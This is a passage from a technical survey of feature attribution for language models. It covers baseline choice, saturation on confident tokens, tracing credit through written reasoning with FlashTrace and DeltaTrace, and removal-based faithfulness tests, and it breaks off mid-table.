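| Word in the gap | P("positive") | Weight if the context gives few clues | Weight if the review adds "I loved every minute" |
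|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "good" | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "dull" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 0.701 | 0.983 |
| Score of "superb" | | 0.35 | 0.016 |

The extra sentence makes "dull" unlikely, so the gap nearly always contains praise and "superb" gets almost no credit. Part of the drop occurs because log-probability is flat near p = 1. With log-odds, the two scores would be 6.1 and 2.8.

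The full calculation runs the model once for every vocabulary token at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt needs 1.5 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts.

One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", followed by a question about its launch date. A small Llama model split the label into two tokens, "Pass" and "age", and "age" got a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place would have made the response more likely. One such token was "entence", as in "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model's answer became more coherent. A negative score can therefore point to wording that is unfamiliar to the model.

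#### When the replacement restores the evidence

Likely replacements fit the context, which is both their strength and their main weakness. If a language model fills a gap in a glowing review, it will usually insert more praise. Suppose 90% of the sampled words support the prediction exactly as much as the original, and the other 10% are neutral. The average drop is then a tenth of the drop with a neutral replacement. For a confident prediction that already has small drops, the word's attribution score may round to zero.

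Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. "Superb" may add little information to a clearly enthusiastic review, and a low score correctly reflects this. But a user who wants to find the words that express the enthusiasm could see none highlighted, because each can be guessed from the others. A mask token can cause the same problem less visibly, since the model may infer the missing word internally.

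Shilpika and colleagues' results suggest that entropy can help to recognise these cases by separating redundant words from irrelevant ones. Alongside each score, they computed the entropy of the weights B(w), which is low if only a few words could fill the gap and high if many could. Most tokens with near-zero scores had low entropy, so the model could have guessed them from the rest of the prompt. If a token has a near-zero score but high entropy, the context doesn't imply it and the response hardly depends on it.

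The older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more tokens with near-zero scores and high entropy. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete training and expect such tokens to be rare in reasonable prompts. Their view seems too strong, because in a story about "Dr. Chang" climbing a mountain, nobody could guess her surname from the context, and it may not affect how the story continues.

When sampled replacements give a word a low score, it also helps to look at the individual results and not only their average. If "stunning" and "lovely" leave p at 0.999 but "dull" lowers it to 0.4, the prediction depends on the kind of word in that position, even if the average hardly moves.

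### Starting from an undecided prediction

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a reference prediction instead of choosing a baseline input. This prediction gives every class the same probability, so it has maximum entropy, and the paper treats it as the absence of evidence.

FRInGe starts at the real input and gradually changes it until the model is as undecided as possible. It first computes a series of intermediate target predictions by taking the square root of each probability, which turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and following the shortest curve on that sphere. With two classes and a starting probability of 0.9991, the probability halfway along this curve is 0.84, compared with 0.953 halfway along the scaling path in the additive model, so FRInGe takes more of its steps where the prediction changes.

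Next, the method searches for small changes to the input that move the model towards each planned prediction, limiting the size of every step. It then adds up the gradients of the predicted class's logit along this path. The scores account for the change in the logit between the input and the point where the search ends, even if the prediction never becomes fully uncertain.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six image classifiers. It clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. They did not test it on text, where it would face at least two difficulties:

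- The search follows gradients from the original input, so in the either-word model it would never start, just like projected gradient descent.
- Equal probabilities are a strange reference for a language model. Without any information, a good model should still expect "the" more often than a rare chemical name.

The framework allows other references, including a tie between two chosen classes. For text, a tie between the predicted token and a foil would be more natural, because the explanation would show what led the model to predict "barking" rather than "crying".

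### Whether any baseline is neutral

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a baseline as an input meant to represent the "absence" of a feature. According to Martino and Tschiatschek, it argues that different baselines represent different kinds of absence, so no single one is right for every purpose. The options for text fit this view, since a baseline can represent a deleted word, an unknown word or a typical word, and a model may respond differently to each.

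Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, agree that an attribution means nothing without a baseline, just as a car's speed means nothing without a reference point. But they think one choice is natural. For images, they recommend an all-zero input, since people and models both treat black as the starting point for pixel values. They acknowledge that the model's output for this input won't be zero. DETR, a model that finds objects in images, still reports objects and their positions for a completely black image.

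Their argument is hard to apply to text, because zero has no comparable meaning for an embedding. They also want to judge attributions by how closely the scores add up to the change in output. This test can't show which baseline is best, because with enough steps the IG scores add up correctly even with the padding token as the baseline, which leaves the additive model at p = 0.953.

No baseline is neutral, but some are better than others. A user can reject a baseline if the model makes the same prediction on it, if the model never learned to process it, or if comparing the text with it doesn't answer the user's question. If several baselines remain and give different scores, the explanation should identify the one used.

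### A rule for choosing, and a check

The choice should start from what the user wants to know and what the model learned in training:

- To find out whether the prediction would survive an edit, make that edit. Delete the word or phrase, and read the result to make sure that it hasn't acquired a new meaning.
- For a model that learned to fill in masks, start with the mask token. With IG, compare it with a zero vector as well.
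- For a left-to-right model, delete whole phrases or sentences where the remaining text still makes sense. For IG, try zero vectors, whitespace and the padding token, after checking which token the software actually uses for padding.
- To measure what a word adds to its context, use likely words, and look at the separate results as well as the average.

Before computing scores, the user should run the model on each candidate baseline at the same length as the original text. A baseline is unsuitable if its log-odds are close to those of the original text. If this is true of every candidate, the model may favour this answer whatever the input. Another real text that gets a different answer can then serve as the baseline, and the scores will explain the difference in log-odds between the two texts.

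The sensitivity check repeats the explanation with at least two other kinds of replacement. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses deletion, an attention mask and the mask token, and averages its results over all three. For a single prediction, it is better to compare the three rankings before averaging, because averaging would hide the conflict when a word ranks first with one replacement and last with another, and would place that word in the middle.

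The comparison should use log-odds and keep the signs of the scores. In the additive model, "superb", "moving" and "film" score 4, 4 and 0 with a neutral replacement, and 2, 2 and −2 with the padding token. Each score falls by 2, so the gaps between words stay the same. If the gaps change too, the replacement is interacting with the rest of the text, and only the words that rank highly with every suitable replacement are safe to report as important.

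## Explaining confident tokens in generated text

A classifier makes one prediction per text. A language model that writes an answer makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. To explain a whole answer, users commonly add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = sum over positions t of log P(token t | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

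*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used this sum as the target score for both LIME and a form of integrated gradients (IG), to examine whether a model's answer and its later explanation of that answer depend on the same prompt words. The gradient of this sum weights the answer's tokens very unequally.

### How much each output token counts

The gradient of one token's log-probability is 1 − p times the gradient of its log-odds, so for the whole answer

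gradient of log P(answer) = sum over t of (1 − p_t) × gradient of the log-odds of token t

Suppose a model answers "Where were the 1900 Olympics?" with "In Paris." It gives "Paris" and the full stop probabilities close to 1, but it could just as well have left out "In".

| Output token | p | Weight 1 − p | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 97.8% |
| "Paris" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.0% |
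| "." | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

The explanation therefore covers almost entirely why the answer begins with "In". If "Where" adds 2 to the log-odds of "In", "1900" adds 6 to the log-odds of "Paris", and neither has any other effect, gradient × input gives "Where" a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and "1900" a score of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06.

For a single output token, switching from the log-probability to the log-odds multiplies every gradient × input score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. When the scores are summed over several output tokens, each output token has its own factor, so the switch can reverse the ranking. With summed log-odds, "Where" scores 2 and "1900" scores 6. Rescaling the summed log-probability scores can't recover these values, because the sum has already combined the output tokens' contributions.

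Correcting for length doesn't help either. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a response by averaging its log-probabilities and exponentiating the result. This multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so "In" still has 97.8% of the weight.

Methods that evaluate the model further from the input are less affected. Removing "1900" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.20, a drop of 1.61 in log-probability. Removing "Where" lowers the probability of "In" from 0.5 to 0.12, a drop of 1.43. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "1900" first. IG with the same replacements gives the same two scores, because the weight of "Paris" rises as its probability falls along the path. But if other words in the prompt keep the probability of "Paris" at 0.99 after the removal, leave-one-out gives "1900" a score near zero.

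### Separate maps, log-odds and contrasts

The most direct remedy is to explain each output token separately, so that an uncertain "In" can't obscure the explanation of "Paris". Each token then gets its own map, and the user has to decide which input tokens can receive a score. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If earlier output can receive a score, the map for "noir" highlights "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive one, the map highlights "black". To score only the prompt, the software keeps "Le chien est" in the model's input but leaves it out of the IG path.

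Over 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution when they were eligible to receive it, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen warns against concluding from such an attribution map that the prompt hardly mattered. A developer investigating an invented fact in a summary might see most of the attribution on the summary's preceding words and conclude that the source document played no part. To check whether it did, the developer has to restrict the scores to the source document.

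Separate maps take more computation, and a 300-token answer produces 300 of them. Adding up the tokens' log-odds instead gives one map that weights every output token equally, but the total has no simple meaning. For example, the log-odds of the three tokens in "In Paris." add up to 11.5, while the log-odds of the complete answer are −0.02. Equal weights also give the full stop as much influence as "Paris", and most tokens in a long answer are there for grammar or style.

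Yu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for the log-odds from tracing predictions to training documents rather than to input tokens. In one example, a document that taught the relevant fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the log-probability and first with the log-odds. On an existing benchmark, the log-odds improved all three methods they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9. In the setting where the log-odds found 35% of the right documents, the log-probability found 30% when they kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Nobody has shown that the same holds for output tokens, but if it does, it would be worth choosing the tokens that carry the answer as well as changing their weights.

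Contrasting the answer with another one automatically removes the tokens they share at the start. In the log-probability of "In Paris." minus that of "In London.", the word "In" cancels out because both answers start with it. At the next position, the difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "London", which has no factor that shrinks with confidence. After that, the model is continuing different text for each answer, so later tokens don't cancel, and any uncertain ones can dominate again. Explaining only the first token at which the answers differ is therefore safest.

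The *Jacobian Scopes* methods of Liu and colleagues can explain the whole next-token distribution, or its uncertainty, instead of one token's logit. These versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their scores may still be tiny for a confident token, because small input changes barely affect a distribution with nearly all its probability on one token.

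For a short factual answer, the user can explain the one or two tokens that state the fact, using either their log-odds or the difference between their logits and those of a named alternative. The summed log-probability is the better target for explaining the whole response, provided that the method measures the effect of actual changes to the input and does not rely on the gradient alone.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

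Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pens. How many pens does she have?", a model might write "3 × 12 = 36" and then the answer, "36". The model can copy the number from its reasoning, so the answer token is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) measured this leakage in four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. With the reasoning in context, the average loss on the answer tokens, −log p, was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. For values this small, the loss is almost equal to 1 − p, so it also shows how little weight the answer's gradient has. Removing the reasoning raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65, which corresponds to a fall in the typical token probability from above 0.996 to between 0.19 and 0.29.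 The answer leaked in all four models, only two of which had been trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

Mishra wanted to shrink models, not explain prompts. He scored each attention head by how much the loss rose when he replaced the head's output with its average, then removed the heads with the lowest scores. The saturation also affects gradients for input tokens, because it is a property of the model's output and weakens any gradient of that output. But his head rankings and pruning results can't show how badly an attribution method would rank the words of a prompt.

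As an alternative, he measured the loss on the reasoning tokens. He compared the two targets after removing enough heads to halve each model's accuracy. In the two smaller models, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower when he chose heads by the answer tokens than when he chose them by the reasoning tokens. In the larger models, the differences were 20.5 and −1.1 points, with error margins too wide to draw a conclusion.

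Saturation may not explain this gap. Mishra also scored heads on the answer tokens with the reasoning removed, where the loss is far from zero, and this target did about as badly. A pruned model still has to write its own reasoning, so it makes sense that heads chosen for predicting reasoning tokens serve it best. Someone explaining a finished response doesn't need the model to write anything, so they have to choose the target on other grounds.

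Explaining the reasoning helps reveal the prompt's influence. In the example, "12" in the prompt has little effect on the final "36" but a large effect on the "12" in "3 × 12". The reasoning tokens are still weighted unequally. If the model gave similar probabilities to starting with "3 × 12" and "Anna has", that choice of wording can dominate the gradient of the summed log-probability.

Attributing the answer to the reasoning has a similar pitfall. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses IG to score how much each reasoning token influences the final answer, and describes only a small fraction of the reasoning as contributing meaningfully. Leakage could account for some of this, because the sentence that first states the answer can receive attribution that belongs to the steps that produced it.

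### Tracing credit through the reasoning with FlashTrace

When a model copies its answer from its own reasoning, the answer can be traced back in stages, first to the reasoning and then from the reasoning to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) builds a graph of how strongly each generated part depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it, then adds up the influence along the paths from the prompt to the answer. The paper reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods that connect the answer directly to the prompt.

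In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why the direct connection fails. They gave Qwen3-8B a task that required finding several facts in a long text, and applied a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to its correct answers. The input received 19% of the attribution when the model answered directly, but 7% when it reasoned first. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth also fell, from 26% to 9%.

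Their method, FlashTrace, needs no reference input. It runs the model once on the prompt, reasoning and answer, and then works with the vectors inside the network:

1. In each layer, it adds up the vectors at all the answer's positions to get one target vector, y.
2. For each earlier token, it adds up everything that the token contributed to those positions through attention, which gives a vector z.
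3. It scores the token by max(0, size of y − size of y − z), where the size of a vector is the sum of its entries without their signs. It then combines the scores from all layers and turns them into shares.
4. It repeats the first three steps with the reasoning as the target, weighting each reasoning token by its share from the first round.
5. It adds the prompt's shares from both rounds, after multiplying those from the second by the total share that the reasoning received in the first.

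If y is (3, 4) and z is (1, 2), removing z reduces the size of y from 7 to 4, so the token scores 3. A contribution of (−1, 0) scores zero because removing it would make y larger.

In the pen example, "12" in the prompt might receive 0.02 in the first round, while the reasoning as a whole receives 0.90. If "12" then receives 0.30 in the second round, its final score is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29. Further rounds can redistribute the score still assigned to the reasoning, but Pan and colleagues found one extra round sufficient.

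FlashTrace is fast because it adds up the attention weights for all target tokens before multiplying, so it multiplies only once. This works because a token's contribution through an attention head is its attention weight times a vector that is the same for every target position. With 5,000 target tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. A version that traces every reasoning token separately did slightly better in a removal test on multi-step questions (0.116 against 0.128, where lower is better), but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72.

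Since FlashTrace uses neither gradients nor output probabilities, its scores don't vanish when the answer is nearly certain. But for the same reason, it can't explain why the model wrote "36" rather than "32". It also takes the attention weights as given, so it traces the information the model copied but not why the model attended to it. Its scores are never negative, so it can't identify words that counted against the answer.

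Yuan and colleagues object that a limited number of rounds misses evidence spread over many weak paths. Their method, for models that also accept images, stores the direct influence between every pair of tokens in a matrix W and adds up paths of every length:

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The constant γ sets the weight given to longer paths, and I is the identity matrix. In one picture, an officer's cap was essential to the answer. It ranked 164th of 176 image regions by direct influence, 51st by influence along the strongest path, and 2nd when all paths were included.

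### Dividing a measured change with DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a fixed response by its summed log-probability, usually including the reasoning, the answer and the token that ends the response. It then replaces the prompt tokens to be explained with the end-of-text token, which may also weaken the influence of earlier text, and scores the same response again. It divides the difference between the two scores among the replaced tokens.

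Like DeepLIFT, it makes one backward pass with slopes measured between the two runs, and it adds rules for the operations in current language models. The rule for multiplication splits the joint effect equally when both numbers change. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so the product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The weight gets its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the value gets its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. These add up to the full rise of 1.6.

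At the end of the pass, each token's score is the dot product of its slopes and the difference between its embedding and the end-of-text token's embedding. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change, so a user can also sum them over a sentence or passage. As with IG, a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right, because they depend on rules such as the equal split.

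DeltaTrace also changes the weights of the output tokens. In the "In Paris." example, replacing "1900" lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by 6 and its log-probability by 1.61, so the slope for "Paris" is 0.27 instead of 0.01. The slope for "In" is 0.72 instead of 0.5. A token predicted with high confidence therefore counts if that confidence came from the prompt. A copied answer still counts for little because the reasoning keeps its probability high in both runs, and most of the change then comes from the reasoning tokens.

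| | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Internal vectors for the answer, then for the reasoning | Log-probability of the response, or of a part of it |
| Reference input | None | Chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-text tokens |
| What stays fixed | The whole text and the attention weights | The response and the rest of the prompt |
| Scores | Shares, never negative | Positive or negative, adding up to the measured change |
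| Computation | One run of the model and one pass per round | Two runs and one backward pass |

Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. In the main test, called RISE, they replaced the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and recorded how fast the log-probability of the original response fell. A lower score means a faster fall. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and includes information flow routes (IFR), the earlier method on which FlashTrace builds.

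| Task | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Looking up two keys in a long text | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Looking up eight keys in a long text | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace had the best score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace scored higher than DeltaTrace on all three tasks that required several keys. DeltaTrace was about as fast as FlashTrace with one extra round (11.4 seconds against 12.2, over 16 examples) and used slightly less memory.

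The test favours DeltaTrace because it uses the same replacement token and target score as the method. That can't fully explain the lead, since DeltaTrace also did better at finding passages known to contain the evidence. But those results depend on the set-up too. On a task where the model has to follow a chain of four variable assignments, Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace put 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 25% for IFR. That large advantage disappeared when Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage and gave FlashTrace three rounds. IFR then found 70%, FlashTrace 68% and DeltaTrace 71%.

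### What a fixed response leaves out

DeltaTrace measures how well the original response fits a changed prompt, but a model that received the changed prompt might write something else. The probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning that could lead to it:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over possible reasoning r of P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

Scoring only the answer after fixed reasoning measures the last factor for a single r. If the user changes "12" to "10" in the pen problem but keeps "3 × 12 = 36" in the reasoning, "36" remains almost certain, although a model that generated new reasoning would probably write "3 × 10 = 30". Scoring the reasoning as well detects the change, because the "12" in the reasoning becomes unlikely after the edit, but it still covers only one r.

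This can make a prompt word look too important. Without the name "Anna", the model might reason in different words and still reach 36. The original wording would become much less likely, so "Anna" would get a high score even though the answer doesn't depend on it. A word can also look too unimportant when the model is close to choosing another approach. If removing a hint lowers the probability of the first reasoning token from 0.55 to 0.45, the log-probability falls by only 0.2. A model that always picks the most likely token could then take the other approach and end with a different answer.

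FlashTrace also leaves out the alternatives, since it examines only the text the model wrote. Nguyen treats rescoring the original response and generating a new one as different questions that need separate tests. To find out whether the final answer depends on part of a prompt, a user has to remove that part, let the model write several new responses, and compare how often it reaches the same answer with and without it. With twenty responses to each version, only a large difference would stand out from chance.

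## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability of the prediction falls. This test can be applied to any model, but when the prediction is confident, a correct explanation can score zero.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, and let R be the set of words that an explanation ranks highest. The two standard measures are:

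comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(only the words in R)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction loses support without these words, and low sufficiency means the words alone support it almost as well as the full text does. Both measures depend on how many words R contains, so researchers usually combine results for several sizes. Yin and colleagues, who adopt the measures from the earlier ERASER benchmark, use 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens.

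The table gives both measures for "superb, moving film":

| Words in R | Additive: comprehensiveness | Additive: sufficiency | Either-word: comprehensiveness | Either-word: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| "film" | 0 | 0.730 | 0 | 0.730 |
| "superb" and "moving" | 0.730 | 0 | 0.730 | 0 |

Both models use "superb", so an explanation that selects it is correct. In the either-word model, however, "superb" has zero comprehensiveness, the same as "film". Only sufficiency distinguishes the two words, because the model keeps its whole prediction when given "superb" alone but loses it when given "film" alone. Sufficiency fails when a model predicts the same class for an empty text, because any selection of words then looks sufficient. Running the model with every word removed therefore helps, as it gives the total drop that an explanation has to account for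 (0.730 here).

The number of tokens removed can also change which method scores best. When Yin and colleagues explained BERT's predictions for Yelp reviews, leave-one-out did best when they removed only a few tokens, but integrated gradients (IG) gradually overtook it as they removed more. Redundant praise in the reviews would produce this pattern, since leave-one-out misses interchangeable words, but they did not test for redundancy.

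### Why a removal test can mislead

Probability is nearly flat for confident predictions, so a test that averages drops in probability mostly measures uncertain predictions. Suppose a test set for the additive model contains nine reviews like "superb, moving film" and one like "superb but slow film", where "slow" has a weight of −1. Method A picks "film" as the top word in the nine confident reviews and "superb" in the uncertain one. Method B does the reverse.

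| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct top word | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average drop in p after removing it | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Average drop in log-odds | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Method A has the higher comprehensiveness even though it is wrong about every confident review.

In real data, removing tokens can have so little effect that the test barely distinguishes good explanations from random ones. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero. The more this reduces the probability of the correct next token, the lower the disruption score. On questions about a paragraph, random rankings scored 50.6 and IG 17.9. On IMDB film reviews, the scores were 84.4 and 81.3. Seven of the eight existing methods were within five points of random on the reviews,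 and the eighth was worse than random. Their own method, which passes the predicted token's output vector backwards through the network, scored 69.3. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so this redundancy and the flat probability curve may both have kept the probability high, and the disruption scores can't separate their effects.

The test may also measure how the model responds to damaged text. Yin and colleagues found that replacing randomly chosen words lowered BERT's probability on SST-2, the film review dataset, by 0.202 on average. Some of those words were probably important, but some of the drop may have come from feeding BERT broken sentences. The test can also err in the opposite direction, since models often stay confident when the remaining words make no sense to people.

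Yin and colleagues saw the damage from removing words more directly in a parser, a model that works out which words in a sentence depend on which. They wanted to explain single decisions, such as whether "with a telescope" belongs to "saw" or to "cat" in "I saw a cat with a telescope". The similarity between the new and original parses was only about 0.8 after they removed the top-ranked words, compared with about 0.95 after they made small changes to those words' embeddings. Removal had therefore changed much more than the decision they wanted to explain.

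Another problem is that the test may repeat the explainer's own calculation. Leave-one-out with a mask token masks each word in turn and ranks first the one whose masking lowers p the most. If the test then masks the top-ranked word, no other method can beat leave-one-out. The result correctly shows the effect of masking a word, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanation describes the model well. Using a different replacement for the word in the test reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because the explainer and the test both still measure the effect of removing a word.

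### Different measures, different winners

Because of the damage that removal causes, Yin and colleagues added two measures that leave the text largely intact:

- Sensitivity is the size of the smallest change to the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens that reverses the prediction. They estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the search technique behind their own attribution methods. Lower values are better, because a small change to important words should be enough.
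- Stability measures whether similar texts get similar explanations. They replace up to four words with synonyms, allowing BERT's probability to change by at most 0.1, and look for the replacements that reorder the explanation the most. The measure is the rank correlation between the old and new explanations, so higher values are better.

The comparison of methods used 200 texts from each of three datasets, with BERT and a BiLSTM as the models. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2. Leave-one-out and LIME replaced words with zero embeddings, while the comprehensiveness test replaced them with padding tokens.

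| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.820 | 0.351 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |
| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 |
| IG | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

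LIME and leave-one-out are best at finding words whose removal lowers the probability, while the gradient norm and the two PGD methods are best at finding words where a small change reverses the prediction. The two rankings differ more for the BiLSTM on the same dataset, where IG had the second-best comprehensiveness (0.606) but the worst sensitivity of any method apart from random scores. VaPGD had the best sensitivity, but its comprehensiveness (0.229) was not far above that of random scores (0.162).

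On each measure, the methods that resemble it do best. VaPGD uses the same kind of search as the sensitivity test, and the gradient norm is equivalent to one step of that search. Yin and colleagues advise choosing a measure that matches the purpose of the explanation. Sensitivity doesn't solve the problem of saturation, however, because its search can't start where the gradient is zero, as in the either-word model.

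A method's results can also change from one model to another. On Yelp reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness for BERT (0.511), but only 0.378 for the BiLSTM, compared with 0.780 for IG. LIME fitted its linear model to at most 800 random variants of each review, which may be too few for reviews averaging 120 words. Its stability for BERT on the same reviews was 0.002, so replacing a few words with synonyms could produce an unrelated ranking of the words. Some of this instability probably comes from LIME's random sampling.

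The averages include confident and uncertain predictions alike, so they don't show whether LIME's lead on SST-2 holds for the most confident ones.

### A test with a known answer

Hao avoided the problem of damaged text because his hand-built networks accept any string of the letters a to d. The networks in this test detect "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc". He repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until none of the four patterns was left.

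For example, removing the "b" from "aacb" destroys both copies of "ab", so the best possible method removes only 25% of the string. A method that starts with the two a's removes 50%. Methods therefore score well on this test by finding the shortest way to destroy the evidence. Leave-one-out does well on this string because it gives all the credit to the "b".

The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, across 100 random strings, for two networks. Lower values are better. One network counts letters, and the other works as a state machine, which after each letter updates a single record of what it has seen so far.

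| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

IG performs close to the best possible on the counting network but close to random on the state machine, although both networks classify every string identically. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. Leave-one-out does well on the state machine because setting a letter's vector to zero resets the network to its starting state. The letter then gets a score if the letters after it would get a different answer by themselves.

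Hao's test also avoids the flat probability curve, because it counts the removals needed to reverse the prediction instead of measuring how far the probability falls. In both toy classifiers, removing words in ranked order reverses the prediction after two removals if the explanation ranks "superb" and "moving" above "film", and after three if it ranks "film" first.

### Retraining after each removal

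Natural language doesn't survive the loss of words as well as Hao's strings do. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore let the model learn from the damaged texts. They build on a test from image classification called ROAR ("remove and retrain"):

1. Score the tokens in every text, including the training texts.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with mask tokens.
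3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure how well it performs.
4. Repeat with larger percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen tokens.

If performance falls faster than with random masking, the scores have identified useful information. But redundant words can hide this. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", so the new model can still classify the review. Madsen and colleagues' Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores with each newly trained model before masking more tokens. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly. On artificial data where four features carried the same information, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but the original test did not.

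They summarise each test by the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal method that removes all the useful information at once. Negative values are worse than random. These are the results for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
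| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-1) | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-2) | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |
| Medical records (diabetes) | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Medical records (anaemia) | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

IG did best on three datasets and the gradient norm on the other five, although the error margins for the medical records and bAbI-3 are wide. Madsen and colleagues conclude that IG is not reliably more faithful than simpler gradient methods, despite needing about 50 times the computation. Numerical error may have worsened IG's results. Madsen and colleagues approximated its integral using 50 right endpoints, and Makino and colleagues found that even 100 steps left large errors for many texts.

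Masking can also leak the label to the retrained model. If the explanations mark "bad" as important in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but may leave it in positive ones, as in "not bad at all". The new model can then learn that "bad" signals a positive review, which raises its performance and makes the explanation method look less faithful than it is.

More fundamentally, the test shows whether a newly trained model can predict well without the masked words, not whether the original model used them. It can compare methods for a given architecture and dataset, but not check an explanation of one prediction by a model already in use. Repeated training is also impractical for very large models.

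### Models trained to handle masks

The alternative is to train the model on masked text from the start, so that the same model can be used for both the prediction and the faithfulness test. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa with half of each training batch unmasked. In the other half, each text had its own masking rate, chosen at random between 0% and 100%. Training took up to about twice as long, but performance on unmasked text did not drop on any of the 16 datasets.

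When Madsen and colleagues masked every token, models fine-tuned in the usual way did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models did about as well as that guess. They also used a statistical test that compares the network's internal vectors for a masked text with those for validation texts. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar. With the new training, it didn't flag masked texts as unfamiliar on most datasets, except in a few cases where every token was masked.

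They then masked tokens in steps and recomputed the scores each time, as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining. The table gives the area, in percent, between each method's performance curve and the curve for random masking. Signed scores rank words by how much they support the prediction, while absolute scores also give a high rank to words that count against it.

| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
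|---|---|---|---|---|
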